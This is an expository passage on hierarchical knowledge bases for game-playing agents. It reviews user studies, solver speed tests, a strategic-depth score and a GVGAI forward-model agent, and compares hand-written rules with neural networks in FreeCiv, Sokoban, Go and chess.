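The students could also list advantages and disadvantages of each format. They described HKBs as clear, compact and intuitive, and found the general default rule useful. They also liked not always having to consider every rule to find the robot's next action. They complained that ASP required them to consider every rule, and some found the meaning of "not" hard to understand. Others liked the "not" because it made the rules sound closer to natural language.

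Some of the complaints about ASP have nothing to do with hierarchy. An ASP rule puts its conclusion first, as in "up :- x0, not y5", and students objected that this runs against the usual reading direction. Printing the rules the other way round would fix that. The survey compared two complete notations, so it can't show how much of the preference for HKBs came from their levels and how much from a more familiar way of writing rules. A reviewer suggested repeating the comparison with both formats in something close to everyday language, and Krüger and colleagues list this as future work.

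Students' main complaint about HKBs was that searching the hierarchy from the bottom up for the right rule is counter-intuitive. Someone who forgets the order and applies the first matching rule from the top will get the default every time.

Students also noted that an HKB cannot explicitly express negation or that something is unknown. Some expected adding knowledge to an HKB to be difficult, whereas others found it easy to add or delete ASP rules. The obstacle example suggests the opposite, at least for exceptions. The students had only answered questions about finished knowledge bases, so their remarks about changing them are predictions about a task they had not tried.

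### What the survey left out

The survey did not include a neural network, so it gives no direct evidence on whether people understand an HKB better than a network. The knowledge bases were also small. The researchers left out the rule weights to make the HKBs comparable with ordinary ASP programs, so the students never had to work out which of two matching rules on the same level would take precedence.

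The questions covered only prediction, one of the three tests of inspectability. Nobody had to change a rule and foresee the effects, or find a fault in the robot's behaviour. Finding a fault can be much harder than predicting an action. For example, a student asked what the shortened obstacle base does in the top left corner can correctly answer "up" without noticing that the agent will get stuck.

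### The speed test against Clingo

Krüger and colleagues also compared how quickly a computer can reason with the two formats. They used Clingo, a leading ASP solver, and the bottom-up search for HKBs. In each test, an agent crossed a grid, and the researchers added up the time it took for all its decisions. The first series had five grids, from 3 × 2 to 11 × 2 cells, with a wall to avoid in the south. The knowledge base was the same for all five, so a wider grid only meant more decisions. In the second series, wider grids also had more small walls in the north and south, and the knowledge bases grew with the number of walls.

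The HKB search was much faster in both series, and the researchers needed a logarithmic scale to show both sets of times on one chart. In the second series, the additional rules also seemed to slow the solver, Clingo, slightly more. Krüger and colleagues say the gap is largely because Clingo usually has to consider all the rules, while the HKB search stops at the first level with a match.

There are two reasons for caution. The researchers generated the ASP programs automatically from the HKBs, which usually does not produce the most compact program. They doubt that shorter programs would run as fast as the HKBs, but they did not test any. Their explanation also seems incomplete, because skipping a few rules in a very small knowledge base can't save that much work. Some of the difference may be fixed overhead on every call to Clingo, which is a general solver for a far more expressive language.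 The result is encouraging for an agent that must decide quickly, but it does not show how the two formats would compare on a large knowledge base.

### Can a rule be read on its own?

An experiment in *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) found a larger difference in understanding between another pair of rule formats, *decision lists* and *decision sets*. In a decision list, "else" connects the rules, and the first rule that matches decides the case. In a decision set, the rules have no order, and each is supposed to be accurate by itself.

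One of their examples is a list of rules for medical diagnosis. The third rule assigns diabetes to patients aged 60 or over whose body mass index is above a certain value. It applies only to patients who match neither of the first two rules, though that condition isn't written in it. To state the rule correctly, a reader would have to add that the patient is not at risk of depression and is not a smoker aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness. Each later rule in the list has more of these hidden conditions.

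Participants answering multiple-choice questions about which cases belong to which class were 17 per cent more accurate and 22 per cent faster with decision sets than with decision lists. When they had to describe a class in their own words, their descriptions were three times as accurate with decision sets, used 74 per cent fewer words and took 71 per cent less time. People mostly described both formats as a collection of separate, unconnected conditions, which is correct for a set but wrong for a list.

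The finding matters for HKBs because, apart from ties, an HKB is a decision list printed in reverse. To convert one into the other, one starts with the lowest level, sorts the rules on each level by weight, and puts "else" between them. The obstacle base becomes:

1. If x0 and y5, go right.
2. Else if x7, go down.
3. Else if x0, go up.
4. Else go right.

A reader who takes "x0 → Up" as a complete statement will be wrong about the top left corner, just as a reader of the medical list may be wrong about a 65-year-old smoker. The ASP program for the same route resembles a decision set, since "up :- x0, not y5" includes its own exception and no other rule overrides it. The experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore seems to favour the ASP style, but the students in Dortmund preferred the HKB.

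The results may disagree partly because the questions differed. The students mostly had to find the robot's action from a few short rules, which is quick to do with an ordered search. To describe a whole class, the reader must combine every rule that leads to it with every rule that could override one of them. If that is the reason, an HKB should work well for answering "what will the agent do here?" and less well for "when does the agent go up?" This is a guess, since the two experiments also differed in subject matter and notation.

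An HKB may also make it clearer than a decision list does that a rule has exceptions. Its first rule describes what *usually* happens, so a reader expects exceptions, whereas nothing in the wording of the diabetes rule suggests that earlier rules limit it. Neither experiment showed people the same rules in both orders, which would be needed to test whether this helps.

Decision sets have drawbacks too, because two rules may match the same case and disagree, or no rule may match. Lakkaraju and colleagues use a tie-breaking method when rules disagree and a default answer when none match, and one or the other was needed in 14 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the data. Their learning algorithm also has to look for rules that overlap as little as possible. The rules in an HKB can overlap freely because its levels resolve most conflicts.

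### Longer bases and misleading rules

Shorter rule sets are not always easier to understand. *An evaluation of the human interpretability of explanation* cites earlier experiments with conflicting results. In an experiment on house prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that longer explanations made it harder for people to predict a model's output accurately. Allahyari and Lavesson, and separately Elomaa, found that larger models can be easier to interpret. Schmid and colleagues found that people can sometimes work through a set of rules faster if it includes intermediate concepts they recognise. An HKB doesn't include such concepts, because each rule goes directly from sensor values to an action. A game designer might explain a move by saying that the player is "in danger", but an HKB has to list the positions where this is true, unless someone adds danger as a sensor.

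Apeldoorn gives some idea of what larger HKBs look like by extracting them from a person's play in three GVGAI games. In the first level of Camel Race, a single rule to move right is enough. The obstacles in a later level add two levels of exceptions to the HKB. In Run, a girl has to fetch a key and reach a locked door before rising water floods the level, and the HKB again needs two levels of exceptions. The HKB for Eighth Passenger, where an elf has to open one or more doors and escape from an orc, uses seven sensors and so many rules that Apeldoorn prints only some of them. A few are still informative, such as one that moves the player up when the orc is at the bottom of the level, which looks like running away. But Apeldoorn concedes that HKBs become harder to interpret as the number of rules grows.

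Even the shorter bases can mislead a reader, because some rules are easy to read and match what the player did but suggest the wrong reasons for it. In Camel Race, some rules make the player's action depend on the position of another camel. The opponents move steadily towards the goal, so their positions show how much time has passed, but a reader might think that the player was watching them. One such rule only reflects the player's short delay in reacting at the start. In Run, several rules for moving right depend on how far the water has risen, for much the same reason. The algorithm has no information about what a camel or water is, and selects only sensor values that go with an action in the record.

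### Scoring a game by its players' rules

If a complicated game needs a complicated knowledge base, the knowledge base might also indicate how difficult the game seems to its player. Apeldoorn and Volz (2017) developed a score based on this idea in *Measuring strategic depth in games using hierarchical knowledge bases*. They extract an HKB from a record of a person's winning run and count the rules on each level. The combined agent uses a version of this score to estimate how complicated its environment is.

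For a game with n sensors, the score is a sum over all the levels, from j = 1 to j = n + 1:

depth = Σ c^(j−1) · C(n, j−1) · |Rj| / Mj

|Rj| is the number of rules on level j, and Mj is the number of different premises that are possible there. C(n, j−1) is the number of ways to choose j − 1 of the n sensors, which partly offsets the rapid growth of Mj. The constant c controls how much more weight each further level receives. (The formula printed in 2017 contained a small error in C, which Apeldoorn corrected in the thesis.)

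The obstacle base has two sensors, with eight and six possible values. With c = 2, chosen here for illustration, its score is:

| Level | Rules | Possible premises | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 1 | 1 · 1 · 1/1 = 1.00 |
| R2 | 2 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 2 · 2 · 2/14 = 0.57 |
| R3 | 1 | 8 · 6 = 48 | 4 · 1 · 1/48 = 0.08 |

The total is 1.65, compared with 1.00 for the open grid, where "go east" is the only rule. The score rises with the number of exceptions, as intended. But a single rule on R3 adds less than a single rule on R2, because R3 has many more possible rules. In this grid, c would have to be almost 7 for the two to count equally. The altered obstacle base, which replaces the corner rule with "y5 → Right", scores 1.86 although the agent behaves identically, so the score depends partly on how the extraction algorithm writes the rules.

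To test the score, Apeldoorn and Volz had eight people play two levels each of Camel Race, Run and Eighth Passenger. Six were computer scientists, one was a psychologist and one was an industrial engineer, and all were familiar with games. They played the six levels in random order and used a slider to rate the strategic depth of each level after playing it. The researchers extracted an HKB from each player's best winning run on a level, calculated its score, and rescaled the scores and ratings to make them comparable.

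Averaged over the players, the scores reproduced the differences between the six levels well, though they were generally somewhat too low. Apeldoorn and Volz describe the match as very accurate, but it is based on six averages. Apeldoorn had also chosen the games to be increasingly complex, so a much cruder measure, such as the time a player needs, might have put them in roughly the right order too. The averages also don't show whether the scores reflect differences in how hard individual players found the same level, as a measure of *subjective* depth should.

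*Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (2015) discusses a different definition of a game's depth, based on skill: the length of the longest chain of players in which each beats the next at least 60 per cent of the time. It allows comparisons between unrelated games, but the result depends heavily on which players are allowed. If any conceivable player counts, even very weak players can form an enormous chain in Go. The definition also makes a contest over who was born first very deep, although the players have nothing to decide. An HKB for that contest would need at most one rule, so its score under Apeldoorn and Volz's measure would be as low as possible.

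Apeldoorn and Volz also calculated scores from nearly perfect runs, and these were much worse at predicting the players' ratings. How deep a game feels seems to depend on how people play it, including their detours and hesitations. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) reports a related result from a different method. It compares people's judgements and moves in unfamiliar games with those of computer models. A model that looks only one step ahead fitted people slightly better than a variant that looks three steps ahead, and even the three-step variant often fitted them better than a model of expert play.

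## Can an agent learn the rules of an unknown video game as a readable hierarchy?

The extracted HKBs described so far hold policies, and a policy learned in one level of a game may be useless in the next. An agent may learn to turn left at a certain cell only because of where one wall stands, whereas the rule "a wall stops the player" holds in every level. Apeldoorn and the games researcher Alexander Dockhorn therefore built an agent that learns a forward model, stores it as HKBs, and chooses its moves by simulating the game with them. They presented it at a conference in 2018 and in a longer article in *IEEE Transactions on Games* in 2020.

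### The learning track in 2017

Apeldoorn and Dockhorn designed the agent for the learning track of GVGAI. *General Video Game AI*, by the organisers Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018), describes the rules of the track's first edition, held in 2017. Each game had five levels. An agent had five minutes to learn a game by playing the first three levels as often as it could. It then played the fourth and fifth levels ten times each, and only these results counted.

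At every tick, the smallest step of the game's clock, the agent received the score, its own position and orientation, and the positions of the other objects. It had 40 milliseconds to return a move. Each object had a type number, but the agent had to learn whether type 5, for example, was a prize or a monster. Like every agent in the learning track, it received no forward model.

The unseen levels make the track hard for methods that learn a policy. In the 2018 edition, the organisers published the games in advance and let participants train their agents for as long as they liked. One Q-learning entry trained for 48 hours, but an agent that moved at random scored higher on every test level where their scores differed. A deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network, scored 61.5 on a test level that closely resembled one of its training levels, but −1 and 0.3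 on the same game's other two test levels.

### Rules that predict changes

A rule in a policy leads from a state to an action. Apeldoorn and Dockhorn changed the format to

state ∧ action → change [w]

The conclusion describes one change, such as "the score rises by 2". Premises may still leave out sensors, and the weights and the bottom-up search work as before.

The agent has three HKBs, which predict how its avatar (the figure it controls) will move, how the score will change, and whether the agent will win or lose. Its sensors register the avatar's orientation and the type of object directly above, below, left and right of the avatar. The agent ignores the avatar's absolute position when it learns how movement works, because the walls may be elsewhere in the test levels. To save time, it builds every HKB from smaller ones that each cover a single neighbouring cell.

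### What the agent learned about Butterflies

In the GVGAI game Butterflies, the player controls a fairy who catches butterflies by touching them. Hives release the butterflies, trees block the way, and the player wins by catching all the butterflies. Apeldoorn prints the three knowledge bases that the agent learned in a short training phase. In everyday language, they contain the following rules.

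| Base | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | The fairy moves left. | Up moves her up, Down moves her down, and likewise for Left and Right. | If a tree or a hive is in the cell she is heading for, she stays where she is. |
| Scoring | The score stays the same. | (empty) | Moving onto a butterfly in a neighbouring cell adds 2 points. |
| Winning | The game ends in a loss. | (empty) | (empty) |

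The scoring base is entirely correct. Its second level is empty because no action earns points unless a butterfly is next to the fairy. The movement base is correct for all four directions, and it shows that hives block the way as trees do. However, the original rules identify objects only by number, so a reader has to look at the game to find out that type 5 is a butterfly.

The default rule for movement is false, because the fairy doesn't drift left when the agent does nothing. Apeldoorn suspects that the agent happened to see more moves to the left than cases without movement. The mistake is harmless in Butterflies, where the exceptions cover every action that matters. In a game where waiting is sometimes the best choice, it could make the agent plan badly, because the simulated avatar would step left each time the agent considered waiting.

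The false rule about losing arose for a simpler reason, which is that the agent never won during training. It moved at random, so it was unlikely to catch every butterfly. The rule fits every recorded case and therefore gets the highest possible weight, 1.0. A reader who takes this weight as a measure of certainty would be badly misled, because it doesn't account for types of event that are missing from the record, such as wins.

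This rule predicts the same result for every action, so it can't favour one plan over another, and the agent plans only for points. That is a sensible goal in Butterflies, because catching butterflies both earns points and wins the game. If a game gave no points until the player had won, the agent would have nothing to aim for. Neural agents have similar trouble. Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that DQN and A2C, another method that trains neural networks by trial and error, performed badly in games that gave no score during play. With the HKB, though, a person can find the problem by reading a single line.

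### From random play to a planned move

The agent works in five steps:

1. In the training levels, it plays at random and records what happens. It needs less than the five minutes that the rules allow.
2. It counts how often each change followed each combination of sensor values and action, and converts the counts into relative frequencies.
3. It builds the three HKBs from these frequencies.
4. In the test levels, it uses the HKBs to simulate possible continuations and makes the first move of the most promising one.
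5. It compares the prediction with the actual result and revises the HKB if they differ.

In the third step, the agent uses the older extraction algorithm, whose deletions can introduce errors, as in the dungeon example. The fifth step gives the agent a chance to correct such errors during play.

In the fourth step, for example, the agent might consider going up twice when a butterfly is two cells above the fairy. For the first move, the movement base predicts that the fairy will go up one cell, and the scoring base predicts no change in score because the cell directly above her is empty. The agent then uses the object positions that the framework supplies to work out what surrounds the fairy in her new cell. The butterfly is now directly above her, so the scoring base predicts two points for the second move.

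The agent can organise these simulations with breadth-first search or MCTS. Breadth-first search tries every action, then every sequence of two actions, then every sequence of three, and so on. With five actions, there are 25 sequences of two but 3,125 of five, so the agent can't look very far ahead in 40 milliseconds. MCTS is more selective, so it can look further ahead, but it may overlook a good sequence.

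Looking further ahead is useful only if the predictions remain accurate. If each simulated step has a 0.95 probability of being correct and errors are independent, the probability that ten steps in a row are correct is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. Moving objects add to the problem. None of the three bases predicts where butterflies will fly, so the agent may plan a route to one that has left by the time the fairy arrives.

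### Results on ten games

Apeldoorn and Dockhorn tested the agent on ten games from one of GVGAI's training sets and compared it with agents from the 2017 competition. These competitors were fairly simple. The official winner was a basic Q-learning agent. Another chose a random action about 40 per cent of the time and otherwise repeated whichever action had earned the most points so far. A third adapted YOLOBOT, a very successful planning agent, but had to rely on its developers' own collision model, which did not work well.

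In the competition, the best agent in each game receives 25 ranking points, the second-best 18, the third-best 15, and so on. By Apeldoorn and Dockhorn's count, the MCTS version of their agent earned 203 points over the ten games, the next competitor 169, and a random player 152. The new agent had the best average score in five games, and three of its rivals each beat it in one game.

However, the agent's win rate was close to zero in most of the games. In Missile Command, where the player has to destroy missiles before they hit cities, it won 10 per cent of the time, while several rivals won 50 per cent. One would expect an agent to collect points but seldom win if its random training games included few or no wins.

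The agent failed in Frogs, Portals and Sokoban, probably because of how its knowledge bases are designed. In Frogs, the player must cross traffic to reach a goal. A random player hardly ever survives the crossing, so the agent has little chance to learn what winning involves. It also can't predict where the vehicles will be on the next tick, so a route that is safe in the simulation may be deadly in the game.

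In Portals, stepping into a portal takes the avatar to another part of the level. The movement base describes a move as a fixed change in the avatar's coordinates, but the length of a portal jump depends on where the exit is. A rule that is correct for one pair of portals will be wrong for another, and the test levels may place the portals differently.

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the avatar can push a box only if the cell on the far side is free, but that cell is two steps away and the sensors reach only one. The agent will therefore see the same action succeed and fail in what looks like the same state, and no set of rules based on these sensors can predict both results. The simulation would go wrong even after a successful push, because none of the knowledge bases predicts the box's new position.

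Perez-Liebana and colleagues conclude that the HKB agent learns fast, but that neural agents overtake it with more training time. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different games and training times. They also found the agent far weaker than the best planning agents, which have the true forward model. Many of those agents also use MCTS, so the gap probably comes more from the learned model than from the search. A later learned model, described in *Local Forward Model Learning for GVGAI Games* (2020), let agents play almost as well as they did with the true one, except in one non-deterministic game.

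### How fair was the comparison?

The lead of 203 points to 169 depends on Apeldoorn and Dockhorn ranking the agents in each game by average score. The official ranking puts win rate first, then score, then length of game. Under those rules, the HKB agent would have finished Missile Command behind every rival with a win rate of 50 per cent, no matter how many points it had scored.

The second-place agent's performance also suggests that the result depends on the test. That agent, by İlhan and Etaner-Uyar, used Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning. Yet Perez-Liebana and colleagues write that the Sarsa agents did surprisingly badly in the official competition. That competition used different games and a different ranking rule, so either could account for the difference.

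Apeldoorn and Dockhorn also tuned their agent's settings on the same ten games they used for the comparison. The agent still had to learn each game from scratch, but the researchers could choose settings that happened to suit these games. The official competition prevents this by keeping its test games secret.

The rivals' results came from the competition website, so the agents did not all play under the same controlled conditions. This matters more for an agent that uses MCTS than for one that looks up its move in a table, because a faster computer can run more simulations in 40 milliseconds. The competition server was a modest machine with 4 GB of memory. If the HKB agent ran on a faster machine, the hardware may explain part of its lead.

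The standard was low, since the runner-up scored only 17 points more than the random player's 152. The HKB agent scored 51 more than the random player. That still looks like progress, but a repeat on secret games, with all the agents run on one machine and compared using the official ranking, would be much stronger evidence.

### Why did the agent make that move?

Apeldoorn suggests that people can inspect the learned forward model to understand the agent's decisions better. Inspecting the model can help, but it leaves out a large part of the explanation. If an HKB holds a policy, the agent can return the rule that determined its move, whereas the rules in a forward model only predict what each move would do. A person who has read all three Butterflies bases understands most of the game but still can't say where the fairy will go next, because that choice depends on averages from many simulated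 games. MCTS simulations also usually involve chance, so the agent may choose differently if it faces the same state again.

The effects of changing a rule are also harder to foresee. Suppose someone edits the scoring base so that reaching a butterfly loses one point instead of earning two. The predictions change only for moves onto a butterfly, but the fairy may take a different route even from the other end of the level. The reader can find out only by running the search again, whereas with a policy HKB they could list every state in which an edit changes the decision.

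One could explain a move by examining the search tree, which records the continuations MCTS has tried, how often it tried them and how well they turned out. In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) note that a search tree yields relatively little information, most of it hard to put into a readable form. They get more information by using common additions to MCTS that collect further statistics, which their program inserts into prepared sentences. The program works with Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games, and needs no knowledge of the particular game, which would suit an agent that plays unknown ones.

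One of these additions records positions where the search has proved that a player can force a win. The program can then report that a move in the board game Breakthrough guarantees a win in two turns. This is a good explanation because a reader who knows the rules can check it.

Another example, from the game Gomoku, is much less satisfying. The agent chose a move with an estimated 54.91 per cent chance of winning, although 95 other moves had higher estimates, the best of them 100 per cent. According to the explanation, the agent preferred its move because of a different statistic, which also counts simulations where the move came later in the game. A reader will wonder why the agent passed up a certain win. The reason is probably that the other moves were simulated much less often. The chosen move received 1,111 of the 4,671 simulations, and the other 220 moves shared the rest, about 16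 each on average. An estimate of 100 per cent may therefore come from a few lucky simulations, but this is missing from the explanation.

One of their explanations resembles an HKB. In another Breakthrough position, three moves were better on average than the chosen one, but the chosen move was by far the best reply to the opponent's last move. An HKB could express this as a default and an exception, which a reader might find easier to follow than two sets of percentages.

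Prepared sentences can't answer every question. Some earlier systems, such as LogiEx, translate questions into logical formulas, but experts have to write templates for each problem, which is impractical if the agent doesn't know the game in advance. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use a language model instead. People can ask why the agent made a move, why it didn't make another, or what would have happened if it had. The language model finds the part of the saved search tree that the question is about and writes an answer based on the statistics.

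Lu and colleagues tested their system with 21 questions about FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses slippery ice without falling into a hole. The language model identified the right state for 20 questions but the right action for only 15. Fifteen of its answers included all the key evidence. The researchers have not yet studied whether the answers help people understand the agent.

An explanation can mention the evidence and still be wrong. Lu and colleagues print a language model's explanation of why the agent went left, which first gives the risk of going down as 34.1 per cent and a few lines later as 78.4 per cent. The risk of going left is 58.4 per cent, so the first figure would make going down the safer choice. A check that only looks for certain pieces of evidence can miss such a contradiction.

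Questions about rejected moves are especially difficult because MCTS spends few simulations on a move that does badly at first, so the tree contains little information about it. The system by Lu and colleagues can run more simulations from that point before it answers, and these may show that the rejected move was worse. But the agent didn't have this information when it chose its move, so the new simulations can't be the reason for its choice.

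Neither system deals with a learned forward model, which may be wrong. With such a model, a bad move can result from a false rule or from a search that was too short or unlucky. An HKB makes these causes easier to distinguish. If the fairy ignores a butterfly right next to her, a reader can check whether the scoring base predicts two points for catching it and, if it does, look for the fault in the search. The agent could also save the rules it uses in its simulations, so an explanation could trace each expected gain to a particular rule.

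Researchers could also record the planning agent's moves and extract a policy HKB from them. This might produce rules such as "if there is a butterfly above, go up", and researchers could measure how closely they match the agent's moves in new levels. The rules would summarise what the agent usually does but would not show the simulations behind it. They would probably be least accurate in states where the best move depends on what happens several steps later, which is where the search helps most.

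## What happened when written rules and neural networks were tried on the same game?

The HKB agent's GVGAI results are weak evidence about how rules compare with networks, because its rivals also chose their moves differently. Better evidence comes from games where people tried both kinds of knowledge for the same job. The cases below come from a strategy game, grid puzzles, Go and chess, and none of them involves an HKB. The written knowledge consists of scoring rules, lookup tables, decision trees or hand-written program code. As with an HKB, a person can read the explicit conditions it contains.

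### Choosing city sites in FreeCiv

*Comparing Knowledge-Based Reinforcement Learning to Neural Networks in a Strategy Game* (Nechepurenko, Voss and Gritsenko, 2019) used FreeCiv, the strategy game in which Jones and Goel's agent estimated what a new city would produce. It compared two ways for an agent to choose city sites: human-written rules tuned by reinforcement learning, and a neural network. The agent had to gather as many resources as possible in the first 120 turns. A city can draw on 21 map tiles, so each method had to score a site by the terrain, water and special resources on those tiles.

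The researchers wrote 56 rules about 14 features of a site. Each rule adds points to the score or subtracts them. Because good players disagree about what a feature is worth, the researchers wrote conflicting rules. For a special resource on the central tile, for example, alternative rules add 1, 5 or 10 points. When several such rules matched, the agent picked one, and over many games it learned which choices led to a high total.

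The network was small, with one hidden layer of 95 units. It learned from 2,765 different sites in 1,100 games that an earlier version of the rule-based agent had played. Each site's label was the amount a city there had produced in its first hundred turns. The researchers then replaced the site rules in the same agent with the trained network.

Both versions began at just under 15,000 points per game. After 1,000 games, the version with rules averaged 22,400 points and the version with the network averaged 20,500, a lead of about 9 per cent for the rules. The paper's figure of 13 per cent is the gap between the two rates of improvement, 49 and 36 per cent. The agent with the network put 13 per cent of its cities in the desert, which is poor land. Nechepurenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too little about deserts.

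The small data set gave the rules an advantage. It was also skewed, because it included only places where the earlier agent had chosen to build. That agent added up the food, trade and production of the surrounding tiles, so it presumably settled in the desert only where something else made up for it. A network trained on such cases could easily overrate deserts. The rule writers knew without examples that deserts were poor sites, so their desert rules added zero or negative points from the first game.

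The rules had a second advantage that may have mattered more. The agent kept tuning its site rules throughout the 1,000 games, while the paper describes no retraining of the network. The rules were also tuned towards the total for the whole game, whereas the network had learned to predict the output of a single city. The final scores therefore can't show that rules learn better than networks from the same experience.

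The scores at the start are more informative. Untuned rules did about as well as a network trained on 1,100 games, which suggests that human knowledge replaced a good deal of data. The comparison is still uncertain, because the rest of the agent was also untrained and may have limited both versions to the same level. All the games also used one map with fixed starting positions.

The researchers found the network's scores hard to explain, but the rules were much easier. For one site, the agent's log lists four rules, which gave a total of 27 points for a resource on the central tile, resources nearby, grassland and ocean. Unlike in an HKB, though, no single rule decides where the agent builds. To see why the agent preferred one site to another, a reader has to compare their total points, and those totals depend on which of the conflicting rules the agent picked in that game.

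### Predicting a grid cell by cell

The FreeCiv rules assign a value to a site. Other researchers compared ways of storing forward models. A *local* forward model predicts what one cell will contain next from the cells around it, and a program applies the same model to every cell in the grid.

*A Local Approach to Forward Model Learning* (Lucas, Dockhorn and colleagues, 2019) compared a lookup table, a decision tree and neural networks on the Game of Life, where each cell lives or dies according to its eight neighbours. On a 30 × 30 grid, one step of the game provides 900 examples for a local model but only one for a model of the whole board. The lookup table learned the game perfectly from 20 steps. The decision tree needed even fewer, and a small neural network also learned a perfect local model. A larger network that had to predict the whole board at once was still inaccurate after 100,000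 steps. The reduction in data therefore came from the assumption that only neighbours matter, which helped the small network as much as the table and the tree.

The assumption doesn't suit every game. In the GVGAI games Aliens and Missile Command, agents with such models played no better than random agents. In Aliens, for instance, a 3 × 3 window doesn't show whether an alien is moving left or right.

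Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle that the HKB agent failed at, is a harder test than the Game of Life because a box pushed into a corner can never come out, so one wrong prediction can lose the level. In *Learning Local Forward Models on Unforgiving Games*, Dockhorn, Lucas and colleagues (2019) let a random player make 100,000 moves on ten training levels and gave the results to two learners. The first was a lookup table (a "hash map") that stores every pattern of neighbouring cells with the action and the outcome. If a pattern is missing, the model predicts that the cell will stay the same, so the table works like one default rule with thousands of exceptions. The second was a decision tree, which can generalise to patterns it has not seen.

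On new levels, both kinds of model predicted more than 97 per cent of the tiles correctly. This figure overstates how well they predicted the effects of moves, because most tiles in Sokoban never change and a push alters only three. One tree predicted about 99.7 per cent of the tiles correctly on an easy test level, yet an agent that planned with it got no boxes onto their targets. An agent whose model predicted that nothing would change averaged 0.40 boxes. The tree's window covered only the adjacent cells, so it missed the same information as the HKB agent. A tree with a window of 5 × 5 cells had almost the same accuracy, but raised the agent's average to 1.06 boxes. An agent that planned with the true model averaged 2.96.

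*Neural Game Engine* (Bamford and Lucas, 2020) builds the same assumption into a neural network. The network takes an image of the game and applies the same learned weights to every cell and its four direct neighbours. It repeats this step within each move so that information from two cells away can reach a cell. Accuracy was much lower with a single pass. After training on randomly generated levels, the network predicted every Sokoban tile correctly for 500 steps, even on grids of 100 × 100 cells, far larger than any in training.

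| | Lookup table | Decision tree | Neural Game Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 100,000 random moves on ten levels | The same | 1.28 million frames from random levels |
| Input | Symbols | Symbols | Pixels |
| Tiles correct on new Sokoban levels | 97.7 to 99.7%, one step ahead | At least 99.6%, one step ahead | 100% over 500 steps |
| Boxes placed on the easy level | 0.73 at most | From 0 to more than 1 | Not tested |
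| Contents | 5,000 to 303,200 patterns | A few hundred to almost 3,000 nodes | Weights |

The network was clearly the most accurate, but the table does not show how much of this was due to the network itself. It had more training data, and Bamford and Lucas generated its levels so that the player would meet all kinds of tiles, whereas the 2019 models learned from ten fixed levels. A tree might have done much better on the same data. Bamford and Lucas also did not let an agent plan with the network, though predictions this good should make planning fairly easy.

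In other games the network did less well. In Aliens, where enemies shoot at random, it got about a quarter of the tiles wrong. It also keeps no record of anything the picture doesn't show. If an agent picks up a key and the agent's image stays the same, the network can't tell on the next move that the agent has it. An HKB whose sensors report only the visible cells would have the same problem.

None of the three stores is easy to read as a whole. The table of 303,200 patterns is a flat list like Apeldoorn's, but much longer. A tree with a few hundred nodes at least lets a person trace a prediction to the conditions that led to it. A person can spot a mistake in the network's predicted pictures but cannot look up its cause. In the game Clusters, the network predicted the tiles almost perfectly but could not predict the rewards at all, and Bamford and Lucas could not explain why.

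### Go

GNU Go is a free program whose developers wrote its knowledge by hand, in more than 56,000 lines of C code. According to the GNU Go manual, the program analyses the position, lists candidate moves and values each one by the territory it gains and its strategic effects. Hand-written patterns produce many of these moves, including ones that connect two groups of stones or cut them apart. The program works out local fights move by move but doesn't look ahead on the full board.

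The code is full of named concepts. As the GNU Go manual explains, a "worm" is a set of directly connected stones of one colour, and a "dragon" is a union of worms that the program treats as living or dying together. Modern Descartes' *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025), an essay by a programmer who replicated AlphaGo Zero, prints some typical code, which ends like this:

```
if (opponent_dragons > 1)
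  score[pos] += 10 * (opponent_dragons - 1);
```

Although these two lines look easy to read, a reader who trusts the variable names will misunderstand them. They seem to give a point ten extra points for each enemy dragon it touches after the first. But the lines appear to belong to a routine in GNU Go's *aftermath.c*, where `opponent_dragons` counts only enemy dragons that are *not* alive. If a living one is next to the point, the program rejects the point by setting a variable called `safety` to `DEAD`, although nothing on the board has died. The comment above the routine explains that it settles the position after the game has finished, so the two lines don't affect how GNU Go normally chooses a move.

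The number ten is also hard to interpret. The program adds this bonus to several others and compares the totals, so nobody can tell from these lines what would change if the ten became a twenty. An HKB avoids this problem because each rule ends in an action, but it still has the problem with names. If a designer adds a sensor called "danger", every rule that mentions it is only as clear as the code that computes danger.

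The essay also estimates how strong Go programs were at different times. GNU Go played better than about 25 per cent of casual players. Programs based on MCTS reached about 90 per cent. Early neural networks reached 75 per cent without any search, and later ones about 98 per cent. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself, reached 99 per cent with its network alone. With search, it was probably more than 1,000 Elo points stronger than any human. (Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64 per cent.)

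These are one person's estimates, not tournament results. The full AlphaGo Zero also differs from GNU Go in search and computing power, so its lead doesn't show how much its network contributes. MCTS programs had overtaken GNU Go before they used neural networks. The figures for networks without search are better evidence. These networks easily surpassed GNU Go, even though it could work out local fights.

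The essay blames GNU Go's all-or-nothing judgements. The program might use a move on a group that was 99.9 per cent safe because it did not yet meet a strict definition of safety. Rules with sharp conditions are prone to this, and an HKB has only sharp conditions. Open-source programs such as Leela Zero and KataGo have since followed AlphaGo Zero's approach instead of GNU Go's.

### Chess

Stockfish, a free chess engine, offers the cleanest comparison because its developers could replace the part that evaluates positions and keep the rest of the program. A chess engine searches through possible continuations and scores each resulting position. Until 2020, Stockfish computed this score from concepts chess players know, with constants the developers tuned in huge numbers of test games.

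The chess engine Stockfish 12 contains both an older evaluation built from written rules and a newer one that uses a neural network. In the older one, a rook on a file without pawns earns 48 points in the middlegame and 27 in the endgame. For debugging, the program can print a table of 13 terms, such as mobility, king safety and space, most with separate values for White and Black. Below the table, it prints the neural network's evaluation as a single number.

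Even the old evaluation is not always easy to follow. To judge the safety of a king, the program first adds up "king danger" points. Each weakly defended square near the king adds 185, for example, and the total falls by 873 if the opponent has no queen. If the total is above 100, the program lowers the middlegame score by

kingDanger² / 4096

If one more square near the king becomes weak and nothing else changes, this formula lowers the player's score by another 27 points when the danger was 200, and by 98 when it was 1,000. A reader can work out the effect in any given position but can't say in general what a weak square is worth.

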